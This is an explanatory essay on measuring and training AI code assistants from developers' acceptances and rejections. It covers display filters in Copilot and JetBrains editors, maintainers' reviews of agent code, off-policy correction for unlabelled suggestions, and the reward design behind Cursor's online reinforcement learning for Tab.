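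Users committed 69.9% of the agent's output when vibe coding and 62.6% when collaborating, not counting code that the agent itself replaced. Semgrep, a program that scans code for known insecure patterns, found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in collaborative commits and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people.

As with models A and B, users kept more of the code that had more faults. Model B's mistakes were harder to spot in the invented example, but for the real sessions, Baumann and colleagues warn that vibe coders may keep more code because they check less, or because the agent's output suits them better. People also choose when to vibe code, and may do so more often on projects where security matters less. Vibe coders did not accept everything, since users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts in both kinds of session.

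### Later repairs to merged code

Some mistakes that users miss surface weeks or months later, when someone repairs the code. Several research groups have looked for these repairs in open-source projects, starting from when a pull request was merged.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects for at least five months after merging. It compared lines from pull requests attributed to coding agents with lines from people's pull requests to the same projects. When each pull request had equal weight, agents' lines were 17% less likely than people's to be changed at any given moment (interval from 7% to 25%). The difference wasn't statistically significant when each line had equal weight, which let a few very large pull requests dominate.

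These results are evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but they are weak evidence of whether it is correct, since developers also change code that works. Rahman and colleagues classified about 36% of the changes to agents' code as bug fixes, compared with 33% of the changes to people's code.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' lines of code changed at about the same rate as people's overall, but were changed more often to fix bugs. Within 180 days of merging, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

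The higher repair rate for agents' code may depend on how Xia and Miller identified bug fixes. They mainly used rules based on keywords and standard labels in the commit messages, with a language model for unclear cases. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the same design to their own data and found that the result for bug fixes changed with how the fixes were classified. They also compared classifiers with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about as well as two people agree with each other. The higher repair rate is plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on its size.

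The 4.0% figure is only a rough measure of how many of the agents' lines were wrong. Bug-fixing commits often change correct lines near the bug, and the figure leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. All of this code had also been accepted into a project, usually after a review, so the worst code had probably been filtered out. Code retention is uncertain as a training signal in the same way, since a line can stay in a file for months only because nobody has looked at it.

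### Code that passes tests but fails review

Automatic tests check correctness more directly than user acceptance does, yet people often reject code that passes the tests. In open-source projects, maintainers review proposed changes and decide which to merge.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and found none ready to merge. Typical problems were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

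METR (2026) repeated the comparison with maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source projects in which an issue counts as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. METR mixed in human-written changes and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

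The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that had passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. METR made the adjustment by having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, of which they accepted only 68%.

Some of the rejected AI changes were correct but verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. These belong with the rejected but correct suggestions in the first table, although here the reviewer may have had a good reason to reject them. Other changes passed the tests but were wrong, because they broke something elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the original problem.

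The study is limited evidence about current agents. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human changes, which shows that even an expert's rejection is a noisy signal.

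Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks created by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote criteria for every task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would reject any change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution receives a weighted total across the criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover whether the code behaves correctly, whether it breaks anything that worked before, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

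Tests can reject correct code as well as pass faulty code. Lu and colleagues point out that this happens when tests require a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. A version of the four-case table therefore still applies when a company replaces users' acceptances with tests as its training reward.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on the full set. Models have improved quickly since then, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Because these scores are weighted, 45.5% is not the share of Opus 5.5's work that maintainers would merge.

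The new version puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A good solution fixes both, but a user who asked about the first bug would see that it was gone and probably accept a solution that fixed only that one.

Even code that maintainers have merged isn't always correct. While checking the new tasks, one of Cognition's agents found a security vulnerability in a project's merged solution, and the company reported it to the maintainer.

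### When the user can notice a defect

None of these studies timed different kinds of defect, so the timings below are partly inference.

In the few seconds before pressing Tab, a developer can notice problems visible in the text itself, such as code in the wrong language, code unrelated to the task, and plain slips like `sum(items)`. Someone who knows the project well may also recognise a function that already exists elsewhere. The developer will notice the missing check for an empty basket only if they think of empty baskets.

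The developer has usually run the code within an hour. By then the editor has marked any name that doesn't exist, and ordinary use has exposed crashes and obviously wrong results. With a coding agent, the user can also see whether the new feature does roughly what they asked for. Cursor usually gets feedback on Composer's edits within this hour, so these faults can affect the reward. Copilot's checks stop after ten minutes and will catch fewer of them. A bug that appears only when the basket is empty will be found only if somebody tries an empty basket or has written a test for it.

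Other defects can take months to appear. Customers may rarely trigger the faulty case, or nobody may notice that the same logic is copied into five places until a colleague tries to extend the code. In *Will It Survive?*, lines that were changed, for any reason, had lasted a median of about 40 days. Bug fixes can come sooner, and Xia and Miller found that the gap between agents' and people's code opened almost immediately after merging. But a security hole can stay in a project until somebody attacks or audits it, and by then the company may have trained several newer models on the original acceptance.

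## Predicting acceptance to decide when to show a suggestion

To build a display filter, a company can train a small model to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion, using logged acceptances and rejections as labels.

### Two early systems

Since the end of 2020, JetBrains, which makes code editors such as IntelliJ IDEA and PyCharm, has used small models trained on its users' choices. It started with an older kind of completion, in which the editor lists names that would fit at the cursor, such as the project's variables and functions. Hand-written rules previously ordered this list. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) describes a ranking model that JetBrains trained on logs from users of pre-release versions.

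The logs contained no code. The editor calculated features on the user's machine, such as how much of the word the developer had typed and whether they had chosen the same name before, and sent only those. In each list, the name the developer ended up with was labelled 1 and the others 0, even if the developer typed the name in full instead of selecting it. Ignoring a list therefore reveals much more than ignoring a grey-text completion, because what the developer types still shows which entry was right.

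JetBrains then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the old rules or the ranking model. The 231 users with the old rules typed an average of 2.073 characters per completion, and the 246 with the ranking model typed 1.832, about 12% fewer. The ranking-model group also selected a name from the list more often (29.2% of the time, compared with 24.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant at the researchers' strict threshold. The fall in typing is the more convincing result because it measures effort saved.

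In 2022, Copilot's VS Code plugin used a small model to decide whether to request a suggestion. The model was a logistic regression over 11 features, including the programming language, the character before the cursor and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. It multiplied each feature by a fixed weight, added the results to get *z*, and converted *z* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). By default, the plugin skipped the request if the score was below 0.15.

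The weights are fairly intuitive. A closing parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of −0.999 and an opening one had a weight of 0.932, presumably because a developer who has just opened a parenthesis still has something to put in it. With everything else equal, replacing the closing parenthesis with an opening one multiplies the predicted odds of acceptance by e^1.931, or about 7. This raises a score of 5% to 27%, which is high enough for the plugin to send the request. The filter did not apply to a separate panel where developers could ask for several suggestions.

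GitHub never published the filter's training target, so it isn't certain that a score of 15% meant a 15% chance of acceptance. GitHub (2023) reported that a "lightweight client-side model", presumably this one, had reduced unwanted suggestions by 4.5% and raised acceptance rates. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* reports a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate from a later version of the filtering. In both announcements, GitHub uses acceptance to evaluate the finished filter. Acceptance was probably the training label as well, because Mozannar and colleagues write that a minimal version of their filter, which predicts acceptance, went into Copilot after they presented the work to GitHub.

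### When a suggestion is worth showing

Developers spend time reading a suggestion even if they reject it. In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues use this to derive how likely acceptance must be for a suggestion to save time on average.

Let *W* be the time the developer needs to write the code without help. If the assistant shows a suggestion, the developer waits for it (latency, *L*) and checks it (verification, *V*). With probability *p* they accept it and spend time *E* editing it. Otherwise they reject it and write the code themselves, which takes *W*. Showing the suggestion saves time if

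*L* + *V* + *pE* + (1 − *p*)*W* < *W*

Subtracting (1 − *p*)*W* from both sides leaves *L* + *V* + *pE* < *pW*, and rearranging gives

*p* > (*V* + *L*) / (*W* − *E*)

Suppose checking takes 3 seconds, the developer doesn't have to wait, writing takes 20 seconds and editing takes 5. The threshold is 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. At 20%, the expected time with the suggestion is 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 20 seconds, the same as without it. At 40% the suggestion saves 3 seconds on average, and at 10% it wastes 1.5. If the developer also stops for 1.5 seconds to wait for the suggestion, the threshold rises to 30%.

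The derivation assumes that the developer either accepts or rejects the suggestion, and that editing it takes less time than writing the code. It also assumes, more doubtfully, that a rejected suggestion has no effect on the writing that follows. A developer might reject a line but notice in it the function name they were trying to remember. If writing after a rejection takes *W*ʳ instead of *W*, the threshold becomes (*V* + *L* + *W*ʳ − *W*) / (*W*ʳ − *E*). If the rejected suggestion shortens the writing from 20 seconds to 18, the threshold falls from 20% to 8%. If it breaks the developer's concentration and the writing takes 22 seconds, the threshold rises to 29%.

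Editing time is also easy to underestimate, because it should include repairs made long after the acceptance. If one accepted suggestion in 60 contains a bug that takes five minutes to fix the following week, those fixes add an average of 5 seconds per acceptance, which raises *E* to 10 seconds and the threshold to 30%. A company that tracks edits for only ten minutes after acceptance would miss these repairs and set the threshold too low.

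The threshold also differs between suggestions. A long suggestion might take 10 seconds to check and 20 to edit, but replace 100 seconds of writing, so it is worth showing if the chance of acceptance is above 12.5%. A fixed threshold of 20% would hide some long suggestions that would save time on average.

An ideal filter would estimate all these times for each suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict verification time from their logs, but their best model explained only 13% of its variance, and they expected editing and writing times to be harder still. So they predicted only the chance of acceptance.

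### Replaying Copilot's logs

Conditional suggestion display from human feedback (CDHF) works in two stages. When the developer pauses, one model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the recent session, before Copilot generates anything. If the estimate is clear enough, for example because the developer has rejected the last 30 suggestions, CDHF decides immediately, without generating a suggestion. Otherwise, Copilot generates one, and another model estimates the chance of acceptance with the suggestion as an additional input.

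The researchers chose a minimum share of hidden suggestions that the developer would have rejected, then set the cut-offs to meet it. The filter can therefore work without time measurements, but its cut-offs aren't the time-saving threshold derived above.

The method was tested on two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who wrote Python with Copilot and saw 168,807 suggestions. The prediction model was right 81.1% of the time, barely better than the 78.9% from always predicting rejection. But it was better at ranking suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it gave the accepted one a higher chance of acceptance 78% of the time. Copilot's confidence and the length of the suggestion were the most useful inputs.

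Some rejections were easy to predict. When the researchers applied the model to their earlier study of 21 programmers, its lowest-rated suggestions included single punctuation marks and the ends of words the programmer was already typing, such as `agonal()` for `diagonal()`.

At one setting, CDHF could have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, 94.7% of which programmers had rejected. It could also have avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. Programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data, so this setting would have hidden about 6% of the suggestions they accepted.

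A stricter setting could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. They had accepted the other 8.7%, which amounts to 4.6 of every 100 suggestions shown, or about a fifth of all accepted suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen to 45.6%, but they expect this to be an overestimate. One reason it is too high is that their formula removes 4.6% of the acceptances, when it should remove acceptances equal to 4.6% of all suggestions. With that correction, the acceptance rate would have been 38%.

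This was a replay of old logs, so it can't show how programmers would have behaved if they had seen fewer suggestions, or whether they would have finished sooner. The researchers call for a user study to find out. They also warn that the acceptance rate, like any metric, stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### A preference for fragments

A company could also generate several suggestions and show the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that this would favour incomplete code. If each line of a two-line suggestion has an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 49%. Showing just the first line is therefore accepted more often, although it gives the developer half the code.

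They tested this with 164 short Python problems that come with correct solutions. They cut each solution off after every token (a piece of text, usually a few characters long) and scored all the resulting fragments with an acceptance model. For the solution `return np.mean(x)`, the fragments would include the single word `return`. Since the full solution was correct, a good model should usually have given it the highest score.

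With only the problem description as input, the model's top-ranked suggestion could be any length, from a short fragment to the whole solution. With the first one to three lines of the solution added, the top-ranked suggestion was a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 of the 164 problems, and the first token alone in at least 40.

The researchers note that their model learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and this could explain some of the bias. But the arithmetic of the two-line example applies to any model that predicts acceptance accurately. The bias matters less for a filter that can only show or hide a finished suggestion, although such a filter may still hide long ones too often.

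### JetBrains' later experiments

JetBrains later built filters for grey-text completions. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes one that runs on the user's machine in one or two milliseconds. Its inputs include typing speed, the code model's confidence and whether the suggestion refers to names that exist. JetBrains trained it with extra weight on suggestions that the user explicitly accepted or cancelled. An acceptance counted for less the more the user later changed the code, so the labels partly reflected code retention.

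In A/B tests, this filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%. JetBrains reported that the share of code written by completion, measured in characters, stayed "steady".

A later paper, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed and less reassuring results for two kinds of model tested in JetBrains' editors. The trigger model controls whether a suggestion is generated, and the filter model controls whether it is shown. The table gives the relative change in each measure with the model on.

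| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Explicit cancellation rate | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |
| Suggestions generated | – | – | – | −13.8% |

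\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

With the filter, Java users accepted a much larger share of the suggestions they saw, but less of their code seems to have come from completion. Completed code fell by similar amounts in all three languages. None of these falls is statistically significant, but the groups were so small that chance could easily hide a real fall of 10%. The much larger trigger test also found a small but significant fall. A real loss is therefore more likely than not, and de Moor and colleagues describe it as a drawback of the filter. The 2025 post gives no group sizes, so "steady" may only mean that JetBrains couldn't detect a change.

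The trigger model had smaller effects, partly because both groups in that test already had the filter. It blocked about 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues call this fall not significant in their text but mark it as significant in their table. They explain that users changed how they worked with completions, which created more opportunities to suggest completions. Replaying old logs would not have shown this change in behavior.

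### Why acceptance can rise while help falls

Hiding weak suggestions raises the acceptance rate, as in the earlier example with 1,000 opportunities. The increase shows that the filter's predictions work, but it does not show that developers are better off. JetBrains used acceptance both as the training label and as one of the tests, so it needed another measure, such as the share of completed code, to detect a loss to developers.

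Suppose an assistant has 300 suggestions to show, and developers would accept 60% of the first hundred, 25% of the second hundred and 5% of the last hundred. With the same times as before, a suggestion saves 15*p* − 3 seconds on average, so the first two hundred are worth showing and the last hundred aren't.

| What the filter shows | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 suggestions | 90 | 30% | 450 seconds |
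| All but the weakest 100 | 85 | 42.5% | 675 seconds |
| Only the best 100 | 60 | 60% | 600 seconds |

Hiding the weakest group of suggestions helps the developer. Hiding the middle group as well raises the acceptance rate further but loses the developer 75 seconds, because those suggestions, though below average, still saved a little time. A company that chose the filter with the highest acceptance rate would therefore hide too many suggestions.

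*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) tested a filter that never reads the code and relies instead on behaviour such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. Before the filter was introduced, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422, or 34.2%. The increase could have causes other than the filter.

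But acceptances per request also rose, from 18.4% to 22.2%, and a filter can't cause that just by removing suggestions. If acceptances per request had stayed the same, even a filter that blocked only unwanted suggestions would have reached an acceptance rate of about 28%. At least 6 points of the 16-percentage-point increase must come from something else. Developers may have become used to the tool, worked on different tasks or paid more attention to suggestions once there were fewer of them. The study can't separate these causes, because it compared two periods instead of assigning users at random, and only nine developers used the tool regularly.

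### Characters per opportunity

Codeium, another coding assistant, promoted a measure that was meant to avoid these problems. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, defines it as follows:

characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities in which the assistant tries to make a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the screen. Their product is the shown rate. Multiplying all five factors cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves accepted characters divided by opportunities. Codeium reported a value of 1.27.

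Characters per opportunity helped Codeium notice a problem that didn't show up in the acceptance rate. The company tested a model with 60% more weights, and the acceptance rate rose by several percentage points. But the larger model was slower, so more suggestions arrived after the developer had moved on. Characters per opportunity didn't improve until Codeium made the model faster.

Nick also claims that the measure can't be gamed, but it is easy to find ways to game it. It does resist the two tricks discussed so far, since hiding suggestions normally lowers it and splitting one suggestion into two adds no characters.

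One is to write longer code. The shop assistant's `return sum(item.price for item in items)` has 40 characters. This loop does the same job in 58, without counting indentation and line breaks:

```python
total = 0
for item in items:
    total += item.price
return total
```

If developers accept the short version 30% of the time, it averages 12 characters per opportunity. If they accept the loop 25% of the time, it averages 14.5. The measure rises by 21%, even though developers accept less often and get longer code that does the same thing.

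Deleted code can also inflate the measure. Nick acknowledges that later edits and deletions don't affect it, because Codeium tracks them separately in the percentage of committed code that came from the assistant. If a developer presses Tab to read a 300-character suggestion properly and then deletes it, all 300 characters count.

The measure also doesn't account for the time lost to interruptions. If every suggestion in the invented example has 40 characters, showing all 300 yields 12 characters per opportunity, and hiding the weakest group lowers this to 11.3. Characters per opportunity is therefore highest when every suggestion is shown, while the acceptance rate is highest when only the best 100 are shown, and neither measure identifies the filter that saves the most time.

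So the claim is wrong, though the measure is still useful alongside the acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in "accepted and retained characters" and a 12% increase in the acceptance rate. Counting only retained characters excludes code that developers accept and then delete, but a model can still score higher by writing long code that developers leave in place.

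### Suggestions without labels

When a filter hides a suggestion, nobody can accept or reject it, so the log contains no label for it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses the same problem in other fields under the name "selective labels". For example, data on pre-trial release can show whether a defendant reoffended only if the court released them.

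A company that retrains its filter on such logs is using data that the filter itself helped select. Suppose an old code model wrote bad database queries and the filter learned to hide them. The company then installs a better code model, but the filter keeps hiding its queries, so the log contains no evidence that developers would now accept them.

The same can happen to a person. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers at a large technology company. A developer's past acceptance ratio was among the best predictors of the next acceptance, while the length of the suggestion and the time of day made little difference. Al Awad and colleagues found that recent acceptances were the strongest predictor. A filter that relies on this history will show fewer suggestions to a developer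 who has rejected many, perhaps during one difficult afternoon, which gives that developer fewer chances to accept one.

Statisticians can correct for some of this if they know how likely the old filter was to show each suggestion. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, examine the usual method, inverse propensity scoring. It estimates the average reward that a new policy *π* would have earned, using records from an old policy *π*₀:

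R̂(*π*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*π*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *π*₀(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the situation in record *i*, *yᵢ* is the action the old policy took (show or hide), and *rᵢ* is the reward, which is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives more weight to actions that the old policy took rarely and the new one would take often.

Suppose the old filter showed database queries 10% of the time, at random. Over 1,000 occasions it showed 100 queries, and developers accepted 25. A new filter would show every query, so each acceptance gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate for the new filter is 25 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.25 acceptances per occasion, which matches the 25 in 100 that developers accepted.

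If the old filter never showed database queries, the log contains no acceptances of them, so every term in the sum is zero and so is the estimate, even if developers would have accepted 25% or 90% of them. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the estimate is too low by exactly the reward that the new policy would earn from actions the old one never took. Collecting more logs from the same filter doesn't reduce this error.

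A filter with a fixed cut-off, like Copilot's 15%, creates this gap because it never shows suggestions that score below the cut-off. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) proposes an estimator that can learn from cases close to such a cut-off, where very similar situations led to different actions. For a display filter, suggestions scoring 15.1% are a reasonable guide to those scoring 14.9%, but a poor guide to those scoring 3%.

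Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of coping with the gap. For a display filter, the simplest would be to forbid the new filter from showing anything the old one always hid, but then filters can only become stricter. The company could also guess the missing rewards from similar suggestions, but this works only as well as the guesses. They found it particularly effective to limit how often the new policy may take actions the old one never took.

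A company that controls the filter can also prevent the gap. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that the estimate stays valid if every action has at least a small probability of being chosen. The filter could, for instance, show a random 5% of the suggestions it would otherwise hide. Users would see a few more bad suggestions, and the estimates would be noisy because each acceptance from that 5% would count twenty times.

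JetBrains goes further and switches its filters off to collect data. De Moor and colleagues explain that they must disable the existing models to train new ones, because the labels would otherwise be biased. This makes completion noticeably worse for the users involved, so the filter model has much less training data than the trigger model. The researchers suspect that this is why, for PHP, leaving more of the decisions to the trigger model sometimes worked better, even though the filter model has the finished suggestion as input.

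Even with the filters off, the logs cover only the moments when the editor requests a suggestion. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) used data from a plugin that made suggestions after certain characters, such as a full stop, or when the developer asked for one. It treated every manual request as a sign that the developer wanted a suggestion, even if the developer then rejected it. Such requests can help identify some of the moments when a filter should not hide suggestions.

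The researchers trained several filters, including a logistic regression modelled on Copilot's, which did reasonably well on held-out logs. They then tested the filters with 34 developers and let the plugin request suggestions at any cursor position. Developers accepted 1.42% of suggestions without a filter but only 0.62% with the Copilot-style one, so it was hiding the wrong suggestions. These percentages are based on few acceptances. The filter probably failed partly because the training logs contained almost no automatic suggestions from the positions where the plugin now made them.

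## Online reinforcement learning from accepted and rejected completions

Online reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model that writes the code, using users' reactions to its current version. This can improve the suggestions themselves, whereas a display filter can only hide bad ones. The best documented case is Cursor's Tab model of September 2025, which Cursor trained with acceptances and rejections as the reward.

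### When the best suggestion is none

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and for many of them no model could suggest the right code. If the shop developer finishes `total_price` and starts a new line, the next function might calculate tax, print a receipt or do something else. Jackson and colleagues argue that even a model with perfect knowledge couldn't predict the user's next action here, so it should suggest nothing.

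Cursor's developers considered using a separate filter to block bad suggestions, like the one in Copilot's plugin, and thought it would work. But Copilot's filter used only 11 simple features, and they wanted to reuse the detailed representation of the code that the Tab model had already learned. They therefore trained Tab itself to avoid bad suggestions.

Unlike a filter, which only decides whether to show a suggestion, this method can also change the suggested code. It is riskier, though, because the model may learn to make more of the mistakes that developers tend to miss.

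### A reward with a threshold

A rejection needs a negative reward. If an acceptance earned 1 and everything else earned 0, showing a suggestion could never lower the model's reward, so the model would learn to show one at every opportunity.

Jackson and colleagues give an example in which the model should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An acceptance earns 0.75, a rejection earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

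0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, which is better than the 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model earns more by showing nothing.

The same design works for any threshold *t*. If an acceptance earns 1 − *t* and a rejection earns −*t*, the expected reward is

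(1 − *t*)*p* − *t*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *t*

Choosing *t* means deciding how many unwanted suggestions one wanted suggestion makes up for. At 25%, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. In the earlier example of time savings, an accepted suggestion saved the developer 12 seconds and a rejected one wasted 3. As rewards, 12 and −3 are 0.8 and −0.2 multiplied by 15, so they fit this design with a threshold of 20%.

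Jackson and colleagues describe the result as a policy that "targets a particular accept rate", but 25% is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion shown, so the overall acceptance rate will normally be higher. If half of the suggestions shown have a 30% chance of acceptance and the other half have a 60% chance, users will accept 45%.

This simple reward also favours incomplete suggestions. In the earlier two-line example, the first line alone had a 70% chance of being right and both lines together had a 49% chance. If users accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, the single line has an expected reward of 0.45 and the full suggestion only 0.24. GitHub reports a similar problem with the original Copilot, which it optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate before realising that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It doesn't specify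 whether it used acceptance as a training reward or only to choose between models.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example because it accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility that Tab will jump to another place in the code and make further suggestions there. Cursor hasn't published the formula, so outsiders can't tell how strongly it favours longer code.

An invented example shows why further jumps could matter. Suppose a suggestion to rename `price` has only a 20% chance of acceptance, so its expected reward is −0.05. If the user accepts it, Tab can offer to make the same change elsewhere, with a 90% chance of acceptance and an expected reward of 0.65. With both suggestions counted, the expected reward for showing the first is 0.2 × (0.75 + 0.65) − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08, so it is worth showing.

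### From a reward to an update

Engineers still need a way to turn these rewards into changes to the model. Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect the average reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the mathematics. For a single suggestion, the formula is

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*)]

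- *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *s* is the situation, here the state of the user's code.
- *a* is the action, which is either a particular suggestion or no suggestion.
- *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*) is the probability that a model with weights *θ* chooses action *a* in situation *s*.
- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for that action.
- *J*(*θ*) is the average reward that the model earns.
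- ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest.
- E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions that the model takes in them.

The logarithm lets engineers estimate the gradient from recorded user reactions. In a given situation, the average reward is the sum of *π* × *R* over all possible actions, and its gradient is the sum of *R* × ∇*π*. Since ∇*π* equals *π* × ∇ log *π*, the gradient is the average of *R* × ∇ log *π*, with each action weighted by the probability that the model takes it. Engineers can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging over the suggestions the model made and whether users accepted them, without trying every possible suggestion.

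The smallest example is a model with one suggestion and one weight, *θ*. It shows the suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), the same S-shaped function that Copilot's filter used. If *θ* starts at 0, the probability is 0.5, and the gradient of the log probability is 0.5 for showing the suggestion and −0.5 for hiding it. With a 40% chance of acceptance and the rewards above, there are three possible outcomes.

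| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Reward × gradient of log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and accepted | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Shown and rejected | 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Not shown | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.2 × 0.375 − 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.0375. It also equals 0.25 × 0.15, where 0.25 is the probability of showing the suggestion times the probability of hiding it, and 0.15 is the expected reward for showing it. Training multiplies the gradient by a step size, called the learning rate, and adds the result to the weight. With a learning rate of 1, *θ* rises to 0.0375 and the model shows the suggestion 50.9% of the time.

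If the chance of acceptance is 10%, the expected gradient is 0.25 × (−0.15) = −0.0375, and the model shows the suggestion 49.1% of the time after the update. After many such updates, the model would almost always show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and very rarely show one with a 10% chance.

A single user reaction gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. In the 40% case, the values in the last column have a standard deviation of about 0.18, nearly five times their average. An estimate from 10 occasions could easily have the wrong sign. With 10,000 occasions, the standard error falls to about 5% of the true value, which is one reason Cursor's volume of requests is so useful. Lambert also describes the common practice of subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward to reduce the noise. This doesn't change the expected gradient.

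The method also learns slowly about suggestions that the model rarely shows. If the model shows the 40% suggestion only 1% of the time, the expected gradient is about 25 times smaller than if it showed it 50% of the time. Online training therefore has a milder form of the problem with display filters, where hidden suggestions get no labels.

In a real code model, a suggestion has many tokens, and its log probability is the sum of theirs. Simple versions of the method apply the same reward to every token. If a developer accepts the `average_price` line that crashes on an empty basket, the update makes the whole line more probable, including the unsafe division.

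### Keeping the data on-policy

The formula averages over actions taken by the model being updated. After one update, the logged suggestions come from an older model, so they no longer give an unbiased estimate for the new one.

Engineers can partly correct for this by weighting each record by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, the same ratio used to evaluate display filters. But small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long suggestion. If each of 40 tokens becomes 10% more probable, the whole suggestion becomes about 45 times as probable, and a few such records could dominate the update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, limits the effect of these ratios by clipping them to a narrow range around 1.

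Weighting also can't show how users would react to suggestions that the old model never made. If an update makes Tab start proposing a comment above every function, the old log contains no evidence of whether users like this, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to find out.

When Cursor described its system, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Cursor received about 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though it couldn't train on all of them. Jackson and colleagues contrast this cycle with the usual practice of training on fixed datasets or paid labels and releasing a new model every few months.

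A short cycle has drawbacks too. If a developer discovers a bug the next day, that feedback arrives too late for that round of training. The users also change from one round to the next, and in GitHub's data, acceptance depended on who was coding. A checkpoint used on a Sunday may therefore have a higher acceptance rate than one used on a Monday, even if the model is no better. Comparing checkpoints fairly requires an A/B test in which both serve users at the same time.

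### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

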